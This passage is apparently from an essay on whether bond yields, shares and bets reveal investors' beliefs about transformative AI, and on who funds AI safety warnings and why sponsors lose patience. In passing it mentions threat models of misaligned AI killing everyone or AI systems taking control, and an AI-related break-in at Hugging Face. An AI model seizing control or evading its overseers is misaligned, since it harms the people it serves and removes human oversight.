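The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The model predicts too high a rate even when it leaves AI out, which Chow and colleagues attribute to its simplicity. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the levels. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong, and they leaned towards the first.

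Others soon cited low interest rates as evidence against forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with human-level AI within twenty years. This is a mistake, because a one-year rate depends on what people expect in the coming year. The thirty-year rate, which the paper also cites, is the relevant one.

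### The rise in rates since 2022

In a Mercatus Center interview on 31 March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the thirty-year real interest rate at 2.75%. This was the highest in twenty years or more, but he thought it was within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. He read it as evidence against growth accelerating tenfold in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty. He was less confident about milder forecasts, and said even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

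The rise from 1.6% to 2.75% is about what the model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, but nobody has shown that it reflects a belief in transformative AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, looked for an effect of AI news on four daily estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. That rate has risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, but in the three-day windows around the releases of important AI models, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Investors may also learn about AI on other days, and Halperin suspects that technology companies are already pushing rates up by borrowing so much to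 build data centers.

The theory has better support for growth than for extinction. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 in the academic version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. For extinction, they had to rely on how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings make the mechanism believable, but a person who expects to die early still lives among people who will lend and borrow as usual. No comparable evidence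 exists for a risk that everyone shares.

Even faster growth would not always raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that growth can take different forms. If it brought new kinds of goods, such as drugs that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. Companies' spending also gives a different impression from bond yields. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the big technology firms' spending on AI makes sense only if growth will be high, although it finds a great deal of uncertainty about that growth.

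### What a bond yield hides about danger

Chow and colleagues model misaligned transformative AI as killing everyone. When they raised the chance of misalignment from 0 to 100% without changing the AI's arrival dates, the modeled interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. They mention this result only in passing, but it matters a great deal for warnings.

On the baseline timeline, there is about a 37% chance that transformative AI will still not have arrived when the bond makes its final payment in thirty years. If it has arrived and killed everyone, the payment is worthless. If it has arrived and gone well, the bond's owner is probably so rich that the payment hardly matters. Ten years of 30% growth multiply consumption by almost fourteen, which in this model makes an extra dollar worth about a fourteenth as much. Investors pricing the bond today would therefore give little or no weight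 to futures with transformative AI, whether they expected it to go well or kill everyone.

Even if bond investors were convinced that transformative AI was coming, nobody could tell from the yield whether they thought it was safe. In the model, the yield differs by only a tenth of a percentage point between no danger and a 15% chance of extinction when the AI arrives. The real thirty-year rate rose by two percentage points in 2022 alone, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with AI.

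A risk of extinction with no prospect of a boom is also hard to see in long-term rates. By the same arithmetic, a 10% chance of extinction at some point in the next thirty years adds only about 0.35 points to the thirty-year rate. An imminent risk of that size would be obvious in short-term rates. If investors put the chance of extinction within the next year at 10%, the one-year real rate should be about eleven points higher than otherwise.

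But Christiano's warning was about AI systems taking control, which people might survive. Expecting a disaster that leaves survivors poorer generally lowers interest rates instead of raising them, because people save to get through it. If some investors feared extinction and others feared a collapse, their trades would partly cancel out. Low long-term rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but poor evidence about how dangerous they think AI is.

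### How yields move when new models come out

Another approach is to look at how bond yields change when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders were already testing some of the models.

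Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same. They also corrected for testing many bonds. Over a window of fifteen trading days on each side of a release, chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. Over thirty days on each side, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out luck.

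The pattern is clearer when they account for what each release told people, which they measure using a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about when the first general AI will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, where chance would produce such a fall less than 1% of the time over the shorter window and 4% of the time over the longer one.

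This is the opposite of what the simple Ramsey logic implies, because good news about AI progress should make a boom or an extinction more likely and so raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations.

Investors may now expect slower growth, or they may have lowered the probability of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. In the simplest model, each release would have to lower investors' forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. The second figure is hard to believe, because investors would have had to believe around the launch of ChatGPT that the yearly chance was at least 2.9%, or nearly 60% over thirty years, and then give up that belief as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi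 also find their estimates surprisingly large, so they look at other models.

In one of these, the gains from AI are unequal. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models an economy where AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those whose savings set the price of safe bonds gain little or lose income from work. This second group saves more, and in the model the interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Alternatively, the newly rich may save most of their gains and put some into bonds. In either case, yields can fall even as investors expect more from AI.

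It is also possible that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this, because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) makes all these readings less secure. Björkegren studied 47 models, including 23 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the median release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the median release of an open one. When he pooled them, the effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so the difference may depend on who profits from AI or who needs to borrow to use it. The timing could also be a coincidence. In his sample, it made no meaningful difference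 whether the Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later, although that difference is the main pattern in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

The interpretation of the bond evidence has already changed once. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a blog post on the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, answered "No". The 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors may well take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because yields on bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to AI news. The fall in yields is compatible with both answers. One explanation for it is that investors became less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of abundance, after each release, and this is the only explanation that involves danger. The data also stop before the 2026 disclosures about Claude Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, which would be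 a better test of how investors react to bad news about safety.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Chow and colleagues suggest that an investor who has studied AI closely and concludes that bond investors are wrong could bet on rising real interest rates by short selling long-term government bonds. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and the short seller would profit from the fall. They estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in US government debt alone, and mention that Christiano had written publicly about holding a short position in thirty-year bonds.

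Someone who made this bet on inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 and kept it until March 2026 would have gained roughly a fifth before costs, but as far as anyone can tell, for reasons unrelated to their view of AI. The bet also can't express a view about whether AI is dangerous, because an optimist who expects abundance and a pessimist who expects extinction would both sell the same bonds. If rates rose, their profits wouldn't show which of them was right.

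A more direct bet would be a contract that pays $100 if AI kills everyone by the end of 2027. Buyers could never collect, so they would offer nothing for it even if they thought the event was likely, and sellers would accept almost any price because they would never have to pay. The contract would trade at close to zero whatever people believed, as would a prediction market on extinction. By contrast, the arbitrageur in Shleifer and Vishny's model knows that everyone will learn the true value at date 3 and that somebody will be there to pay.

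Bets on lesser catastrophes can pay out, though the loser may be unable to pay. *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) describes the investors who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash. They paid for years to keep their positions open, and their winnings had to come from the banks they predicted would fail. Michael Burry, the best known of them, nearly lost control of the trade when his own investors revolted.

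Borrowing is a partial exception, because the borrower gets the money before the catastrophe. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest. This person expects to repay $5 on average, and would gain from the loan at any interest rate below 100%, even if other investors never change their minds. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon could borrow this way to fund work on AI safety.

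The exception is small at more ordinary estimates of the risk. Someone who puts extinction next year at 10% and borrows $100 at 8% interest expects to repay about $97, a gain of $3. They also need enough income or property to satisfy a lender. If they spend the money on safety research and it works, they have to repay the whole loan, while everyone else benefits for free. A few philanthropists' loans would also have no visible effect on interest rates, so other investors would learn nothing from them.

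Chow and colleagues anticipate that some people with short timelines will refuse to bet on rates because the market might never get a chance to correct itself. They reply that this excuse requires believing both that the catastrophe will come practically overnight and that investors will fail to see it coming. If there is any period in which investors realize what is happening, rates will rise and the bet will pay off while the winner can still use the money.

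This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts several years of visible upheaval and has no money on it. But it assumes that rates will rise, and on average they fell around the releases Andrews and Farboodi studied, so a short seller would have lost money then. Chow and colleagues concede that rates could fall before they rise and force the bettor out, as happens to the arbitrageur in Shleifer and Vishny's model. More importantly, the reply is about whether investors will recognize how powerful AI is. They might recognize that in good time and still underestimate the danger, and the modeled rate would hardly differ.

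### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Investors can also bet on AI through shares, but Chow and colleagues explain that share prices are a worse gauge of danger than bonds. A safe boom could raise share prices, or lower them by raising interest rates, and a fear of extinction would also lower them. Still, an investor who is confident about which companies AI will need can make a great deal of money.

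Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to do this. Before he became an investor, he wrote an economic model of how societies trade growth against existential risk. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays predicting rapid progress in AI, and started a hedge fund of the same name. The fund's central idea was that more powerful AI would need vastly more chips, memory, data centers and electricity (Faber, 2026, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*). It invested in companies that supply these things and bet against software companies such as Adobe, using borrowed money to increase both positions.

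Brown reports that on 24 July 2026 Aschenbrenner told his investors that the fund had returned 439% in the first half of the year and that this seemed like a good time to put in more money. By then AI shares were falling. Several of the fund's largest holdings lost more than 35% that month, while Adobe rose. The fund's lenders, which were banks, demanded cash, and on 30 July the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that Citadel bought only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with debt, and that shares in the portfolio rose once news of the sale got out.

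Much of this resembles Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which a specialist with a strong view suffers a loss, asks for more money because prospects have improved, and has to sell at a bad price instead. The lenders acted first, as Shleifer and Vishny said they would in extreme cases. The only large holding that remained intact was a $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Its shares were not yet publicly traded, so banks wouldn't lend against them and could not force a sale.

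But Brown, who used to run financial market research at the investment firm AQR, argues that the 439% return was itself a sign of trouble. The case therefore doesn't show that the fund was right and its backers were impatient. Brown generously assumes that the fund's shares could be expected to beat cash by 40% a year, with yearly swings of about 50%. Its money would then grow fastest if it borrowed about 60 cents for every dollar of its own. With that much borrowing, it would typically grow about 17% in six months, and a return of 439% would come up less than once in a century. He concludes that the fund had been lucky and had borrowed far too much, and that no one in the firm had the job of stopping it.

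It isn't clear that AI shares were underpriced in July, either. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund bought back into AI before prices fell again. Anthropic went public on 18 November at $83 a share and within a week had traded as low as $73.85.

Even so, the fund was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, despite losing 65% in the third quarter, according to the November investor letter in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Aschenbrenner wrote that many of the fund's predictions had come true, but that it had learned "how merciless the market is" when it was wrong. He promised never again to take a risk that could destroy the fund. However, his plans for rebuilding it include borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational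 Awareness relaunch*.

Markets can reward a correct forecast of AI progress, at least for an investor who survives the swings. They can also reward a correct warning if the harm falls on the owners of an asset that investors can sell short. The fund's bet against software companies was such a warning, although it lost money in July. A short seller has much less to gain when the harm falls on other people. If an AI company causes an accident that costs $1 billion but has to pay only $200 million of it, the accident itself lowers the company's market value by only about $200 million. A short seller who foresaw all of the damage could profit only from that part.

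The obvious trade for an investor who thinks AI will be both very powerful and very dangerous is therefore to buy AI companies. In November, Aschenbrenner's fund still had a large stake in Anthropic, and he wrote that he would make it the fund's biggest position even if he were starting afresh. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale. Investors who foresee the power of AI make it cheaper for laboratories to raise money like this, but their fears about AI have no comparable effect. One fund's record can't establish that markets treat AI this way in general, but the imbalance doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner, because shareholders can profit from AI progress, while nobody could collect on a bet that AI will cause extinction. People who want to act on the danger need funding from outside the market.

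## Who pays for a warning that most people reject?

Most of the money comes from a few rich donors who accepted the warning years ago. The largest sponsor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who gives what, reported in mid-2026 that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

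### What a warner has to buy

Researchers are expensive because AI companies want to hire the same people. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes encouraging grantees to ask for more money to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. People who warn about AI risk need computing power because skeptics want to see a risk demonstrated, which usually means running capable models many times under controlled conditions. The *Support Us* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient for computing alone.

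Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, but no grant can force a company to show outsiders its unreleased models or internal records.

Political attention can cost more than research. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that two rival networks of AI donors spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate in a New York congressional primary.

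### How much money there is

The November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders. The table compares their total giving with spending on building AI.

| Measure | Amount | How it was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety grants, 2025 | $566 million | Sum of the figures that Manifund lists, some of them guesses |
| Safety grants, 2026 | $1.85 billion | The same funders' expected giving |
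| People working on AI safety, 2025 | about 1,100 | Estimated full-time staff at 113 organizations |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | about $400 billion | Company accounts, including some spending unrelated to AI |

All these figures are rough. Some grants are counted twice because one funder gives to another. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 comes from the public lists of two funds, while Coefficient's own figure for its work on AI safety, security and training is $351 million. The public lists also lag. In November they showed $287 million for 2026, although Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone.

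Commitments can also cover several years. Coefficient has announced $68 million for Epoch over three years, and Epoch lists a payment of $22.7 million, about a third of that, in October 2026. The expected total for 2026 is therefore not the amount safety researchers will spend that year.

By these counts, four companies spent about 700 times as much on buildings and equipment in 2025 as the listed funders gave to AI safety. The comparison leaves out what laboratories spend on their own safety teams, but even if the true safety figure were ten times higher, the companies would still have spent about 70 times as much. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised 44 times the safety grants expected for the whole year. These ratios don't prove that safety work is short of money, because protecting something can cost far less than building it.

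The September 2025 staff count covers about 620 people in technical research and 490 in policy and related work. It misses many academics and Chinese researchers who work on the subject without calling it AI safety, and includes some people who spend only part of their time on it.

### Dependence on one sponsor

Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the listed giving in 2025, or 69% based on its own lower figure, and should account for about 54% in 2026. To replace its giving, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much in 2025 and would need to give a little over twice as much in 2026.

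Funding is more concentrated than a count of organizations shows, because Moskovitz also gives through other funds. He is paying $29 million of the roughly $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the rest. Coefficient Giving has also been looking for other donors. It directed more than $200 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, but that total covers all its causes, including global health.

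The laboratories' share is harder to measure. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 by Manifund's count and is expected to give $250 million in 2026, about 13% of the total. By 1 November, it had not published a list of these grants.

Governments mostly contribute by employing people. About 135 people in the staff count, or roughly one in eight, work at the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, companies including Anthropic, and charities to fund research.

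AI safety projects lost a large sponsor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues financed the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it probably couldn't honor many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for help, but it also paused most new commitments in the field while it reconsidered its standards. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later tried to recover money already paid to some charities.

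OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, so people warning about AI risk lost a major sponsor just as the public began to see how fast AI was improving. As in Shleifer and Vishny's model, funding disappeared when it would have been especially useful, but the cause was different. The Future Fund ran out of money for reasons unrelated to AI, much like the mutual funds that had to sell good shares because their clients wanted cash. It hadn't lost patience with its grantees or judged them by their results.

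The field could probably absorb a loss of $160 million, which would now be less than a tenth of expected annual giving, but it couldn't absorb the loss of Coefficient. Some groups have reduced their own risk by drawing on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the laboratories' industry body among one research group's sponsors.

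### Can a sponsor judge the work without taking it?

Most rich people can't tell a good AI safety project from a bad one, so they hire someone who can. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from the spring of 2026, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but depend on very few advisers. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people were making AI safety grants at the time. A new recruit at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Hiring one fewer person would usually delay those grants by another year.

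This is close to Shleifer and Vishny's separation of brains and resources, but the advisers partly reduce it by looking at research as well as reputation. A good experiment can impress them long before anyone knows whether the danger was real. They still rely heavily on past results. Coefficient especially emphasizes expanding its best-performing grantees, which makes sense when advisers have little time but puts newcomers with unfamiliar arguments at a disadvantage.

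In finance, explaining an idea to someone who can judge it also risks having it taken. Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, model a trader who has found an arbitrage opportunity. The trader can use their own limited money or explain the trade to a bank that has plenty. The bank might then finance the trader or make the trade itself. Courts can't properly evaluate what the two told each other, so a contract can't fully protect the trader. The economist Kenneth Arrow had described the same problem for inventions. Buyers won't pay a fair price until they know the details, but then they have little reason to pay.

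The bank's reputation gives the trader some protection, because other traders will avoid a bank that steals. Suppose a bank expects future business with traders to be worth $10 million. It will resist stealing an idea that would gain it $5 million, but not one that would gain it $20 million. In the model, the most a trader with unlimited money can earn from a mispricing is

profit = λξ² / 8

Here ξ (xi) is the size of the noise traders' error, and λ (lambda) is how far each unit of trading moves the price. Doubling the error quadruples the possible profit, and so the bank's temptation to steal the idea, but the bank's future business depends on the average opportunity. Traders therefore share their ordinary ideas and keep the best ones secret, so too little money is traded against the largest errors.

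Most of this problem disappears for warnings, because a warner wants sponsors, officials and other researchers to copy the idea. But copying can still hurt a small research group if a laboratory repeats the group's experiment on a larger scale and gets the credit, since the group needs that credit to win its next grant. A more serious exception is a warning whose proof is dangerous. Someone who finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack can't publish the method without helping attackers. They have to show it privately to a few people, and everyone else has to take those people's word for it.

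### Money on the other side

AI companies and investors also spend money to influence the institutions that people warning about AI risk are trying to persuade. In the United States they do this partly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

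The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher total of more than $180 million, because it counts donations to political groups, including Anthropic's, rather than spending on particular races.

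The New York primary was the biggest contest between the two networks. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most in any close race, on a South Carolina Republican who lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

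These results are poor evidence that industry money keeps the warnings from being accepted. Election spending can also work by frightening politicians who never become targets. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's committees, the model for the AI committees, get much of their influence this way, and that their losses in November have weakened that influence. A legislator considering a new AI safety bill may still remember the $8.1 million spent against Bores.

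The results also don't show that voters have accepted the warnings of catastrophe. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but in a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, people who opposed data centers near them mainly worried about the environment and their quality of life.

Safety funders expect to give more than twenty times as much in 2026 as AI super PACs spent on congressional races. They can't simply use that money to outspend the industry, because American law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns and limits how much they can lobby. So a foundation can have more money than it knows how to spend on research while a group that lobbies for a safety law struggles to pay its staff.

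### Is AI safety still short of money?

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact, which suggests that it isn't short of money. Its AI safety commitments have grown roughly sixfold since 2024, and it recently approved $160 million for a single new research organization, Resolution. If good projects are waiting for someone to evaluate them, giving Coefficient another billion dollars would do little in the short run.

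One commenter on the recruitment post, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, disagreed and named five organizations that could each make good use of another $10 million. Coefficient replied that some groups want money from other funders, which is scarcer, and that some projects are worthwhile but don't meet its standard. Others are waiting because nobody has time to look at them.

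The evidence of a shortage is clearer for small projects. Manifund reports that a new $1 million fund received 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the fund paid for 33. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5–6 million a year, mostly in small grants, recorded only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy.

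The field as a whole is no longer poor, but someone who issues a warning can still lack funding. The main shortages now are of people who can judge proposals and of money for work that the largest funder can't or won't support. Someone without a track record who issues an unpopular warning is likely to face both.

### Money that doesn't depend on AI companies

Much more money may be coming. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new charitable assets, with Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels. This money would be for all causes, and OpenAI hasn't listed yet. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with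 a given amount of money, will strongly influence the Anthropic employees' choices. The movement already influences many existing funders, so new donors might not bring new judgments about which warnings deserve support.

Much of this wealth would also depend on the companies that the warnings are about. Suppose a donor who owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares gives $10 million to a campaign for a law that would reduce the company's value by 2%. If the campaign succeeds, the donor loses another $20 million. Such a donor might believe the warning and still prefer to fund technical research, which doesn't threaten anyone's profits. Grantees may also hesitate to criticize the company that made their donor rich.

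The older funders have had such ties too. When Anthropic announced in 2021 that it had raised its first $124 million, the investors it named included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt Sciences co-founder Eric Schmidt, and the foundation now called Macroscopic. Moskovitz and Tuna have since donated their stake. Coefficient Giving now donates any shares it receives from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in those companies.

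Wealth tied to AI has one advantage over the money in Shleifer and Vishny's model. If AI progresses faster than most people expect, AI shares may rise, and donors who own them will have more to give just as the danger grows. But if share prices fall, as Anthropic's did soon after its listing, these donors will have less to give even if the danger is as great as before.

A sponsor without these ties has to raise its money elsewhere. The Astralis Foundation, which has more than a dozen donors, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, roughly 5% of the giving that Manifund expects for the year.

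## What happens when a warning takes longer to come true than its sponsors will wait?

Sponsors usually have to decide whether to renew their support long before anyone knows if a warning was right. A fund's investors face a similar decision every year. Shleifer and Vishny point out that even a sound strategy, buying value shares, beats the market in only about 60% of years. Suppose a client dismisses any manager who trails the market two years running. If each year's result is independent of the last, a manager who always buys value shares has a 43% chance of losing the client within five years.

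Managers who expect their sponsors to stop waiting will tend to avoid bets that take years to pay off. A researcher on a two-year grant likewise has a reason to study harms that will show up within two years.

### Why informed traders wait for each other

Even traders with plenty of money may delay. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, model a market where traders discover one after another that a price is too high. Nobody knows whether they found out early or late. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold, so a trader who sells alone just misses further gains. It pays to stay invested as long as

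chance of a crash × fall in a crash < extra return from staying

If a share is rising 2% a month faster than cash and would fall 40% in a crash, a trader should hold it until the chance of a crash in the coming month reaches 5%. A bubble can therefore last well after every informed trader has recognized it. It may then burst on news that contains little information, because everyone sees it at once and can sell together.

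Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel's *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) documents this kind of behavior, using the shareholdings that large funds had to report to the US regulator. Hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares in the years before the crash of 2000 rather than betting against them, and on the whole they cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management was a prominent exception. It avoided technology, clients withdrew billions of dollars, and Robertson announced that he was closing the funds in March 2000, the month the market peaked. Tiger had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen in 1998, so its clients had another reason to leave.

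An executive or official who privately accepts a warning about AI may be waiting in the same way. The first to act bears the full burden and may achieve nothing alone. This would help explain why the four biggest laboratories, after years of racing, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. It also means nobody can tell from an institution's silence how many of its members are already persuaded.

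### Michael Burry's investors

Burry ran a small California fund, Scion Capital, and concluded from reading the loan documents that many American mortgages would fail once their low introductory interest rates ran out. According to Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010), he began in May 2005 to buy insurance against defaults on mortgage bonds. The insurance cost a known premium each year and would pay many times that if the bonds failed. Because the introductory rates on loans made in 2005 typically lasted two years, he could predict roughly when defaults should start to rise.

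Scion lost 18.4% in 2006, a good year for American shares. Investors who had admired Burry's skill at picking shares, including the firm that had first backed him, demanded their money back and threatened to sue. He refused to let them withdraw the part tied up in the mortgage bet, and he had to shrink the firm to pay out the rest. The bet made about $750 million in 2007. By the middle of 2008, anyone who had stayed since the fund opened in late 2000 had gained 489% after fees. But Burry was managing less money than he had made for his clients in 2007, and he soon closed the fund.

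Burry had a timetable, a fixed cost and an excellent record, and he still nearly lost the trade. Most people who warn about AI have none of these advantages. But his investors couldn't tell whether he was right, and he has sometimes been wrong. In January 2023 he advised the public to "Sell", and two months later he admitted he was wrong.

Burry didn't get a hearing even after he was proved right. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, said in 2010 that everybody had missed the housing bubble, including academics and regulators. Burry replied in the *New York Times* that he had seen it, and that nobody in Washington had shown any interest in how he had done so.

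### How quiet years wear down a correct warning

One quiet year hardly changes the odds between a warner who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% a year and a skeptic who puts it at 1%. Suppose that an observer starts out thinking that each is equally likely to be right, and that five years pass without a disaster. The warner's view gave that a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the skeptic's gave it 0.99⁵, or 0.95. The observer's new belief in the warner is

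0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95) = 38%

An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the chance of a disaster is 10% a year, as a warner claims, or only 1%. After ten years without a disaster, the observer should put the chance that the warner is right at 28%. The observer can lose confidence in this way without making a mistake, even if the warner is right. If the true chance is 10% a year, there is a 59% chance that no disaster happens within five years, so a correct warner will more likely than not have lost credibility by then.

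The loss of faith should still be modest. The observer's estimate of the yearly risk, averaging the two views, falls only from 5.5% to 4.4%. A precaution that was worth its cost at 5.5% will usually be worth it at 4.4%. A sponsor who stops funding the subject after five quiet years has overreacted, unless the case for funding it was already marginal. But a sponsor choosing between several causes may reasonably move the money after even a small change, much as Shleifer and Vishny's investors do.

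Many people in a position to act will hold that position for less than five years. The table shows the probability that a disaster with a true chance of 10% a year won't happen during some common terms.

| Term | Length | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 1 year | 90% |
| US House of Representatives | 2 years | 81% |
| Coefficient's grant to Epoch | 3 years | 73% |
| US president | 4 years | 66% |
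| British parliament, at most | 5 years | 59% |
| US senator | 6 years | 53% |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in January 2024 the typical American employee had been with the same employer for 3.9 years, about as long as a presidential term. Company directors often serve longer, but shareholders of many American companies elect them every year, and listed companies report their results every quarter. Someone who ignores the warning will probably reach the end of any of these periods before anything happens. It takes about six and a half years before the predicted event is more likely than not to have happened.

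Sponsors' impatience matters less when the danger is close. In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned about the next three years, most of which fall within the current US president's term. Impatience could explain why few politicians took up AI risk in 2015, when most forecasts put the danger decades away. It is a weaker explanation for inaction by politicians who hear that the danger may arrive while they are in office, unless they don't believe the date.

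### What evidence could arrive sooner

The observer in the example learned only whether the disaster had happened. The observer can learn more from an earlier sign if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. Suppose the warner thinks there is a 60% chance that five years without a disaster would include a serious near miss, and the skeptic thinks there is a 15% chance. If a near miss occurs in those years, the observer's belief in the warner rises to 71%. If none occurs, it falls to 23%, instead of the 38% in the example.

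So warners who name such signs take a real risk. They also need the skeptic to commit to a number in advance. Otherwise the skeptic can say after a near miss that it was expected anyway, and the warner can explain away the lack of one.

People who warn about AI typically claim that the danger is small until AI systems can do most research by themselves, and large soon afterwards. On that view, quiet years before then give a sponsor almost no evidence about the danger, and the sponsor should look instead at how fast AI is approaching that level. This is reasonable, but the same argument could be used to defend a bad warning forever if nobody says when the dangerous period should begin.

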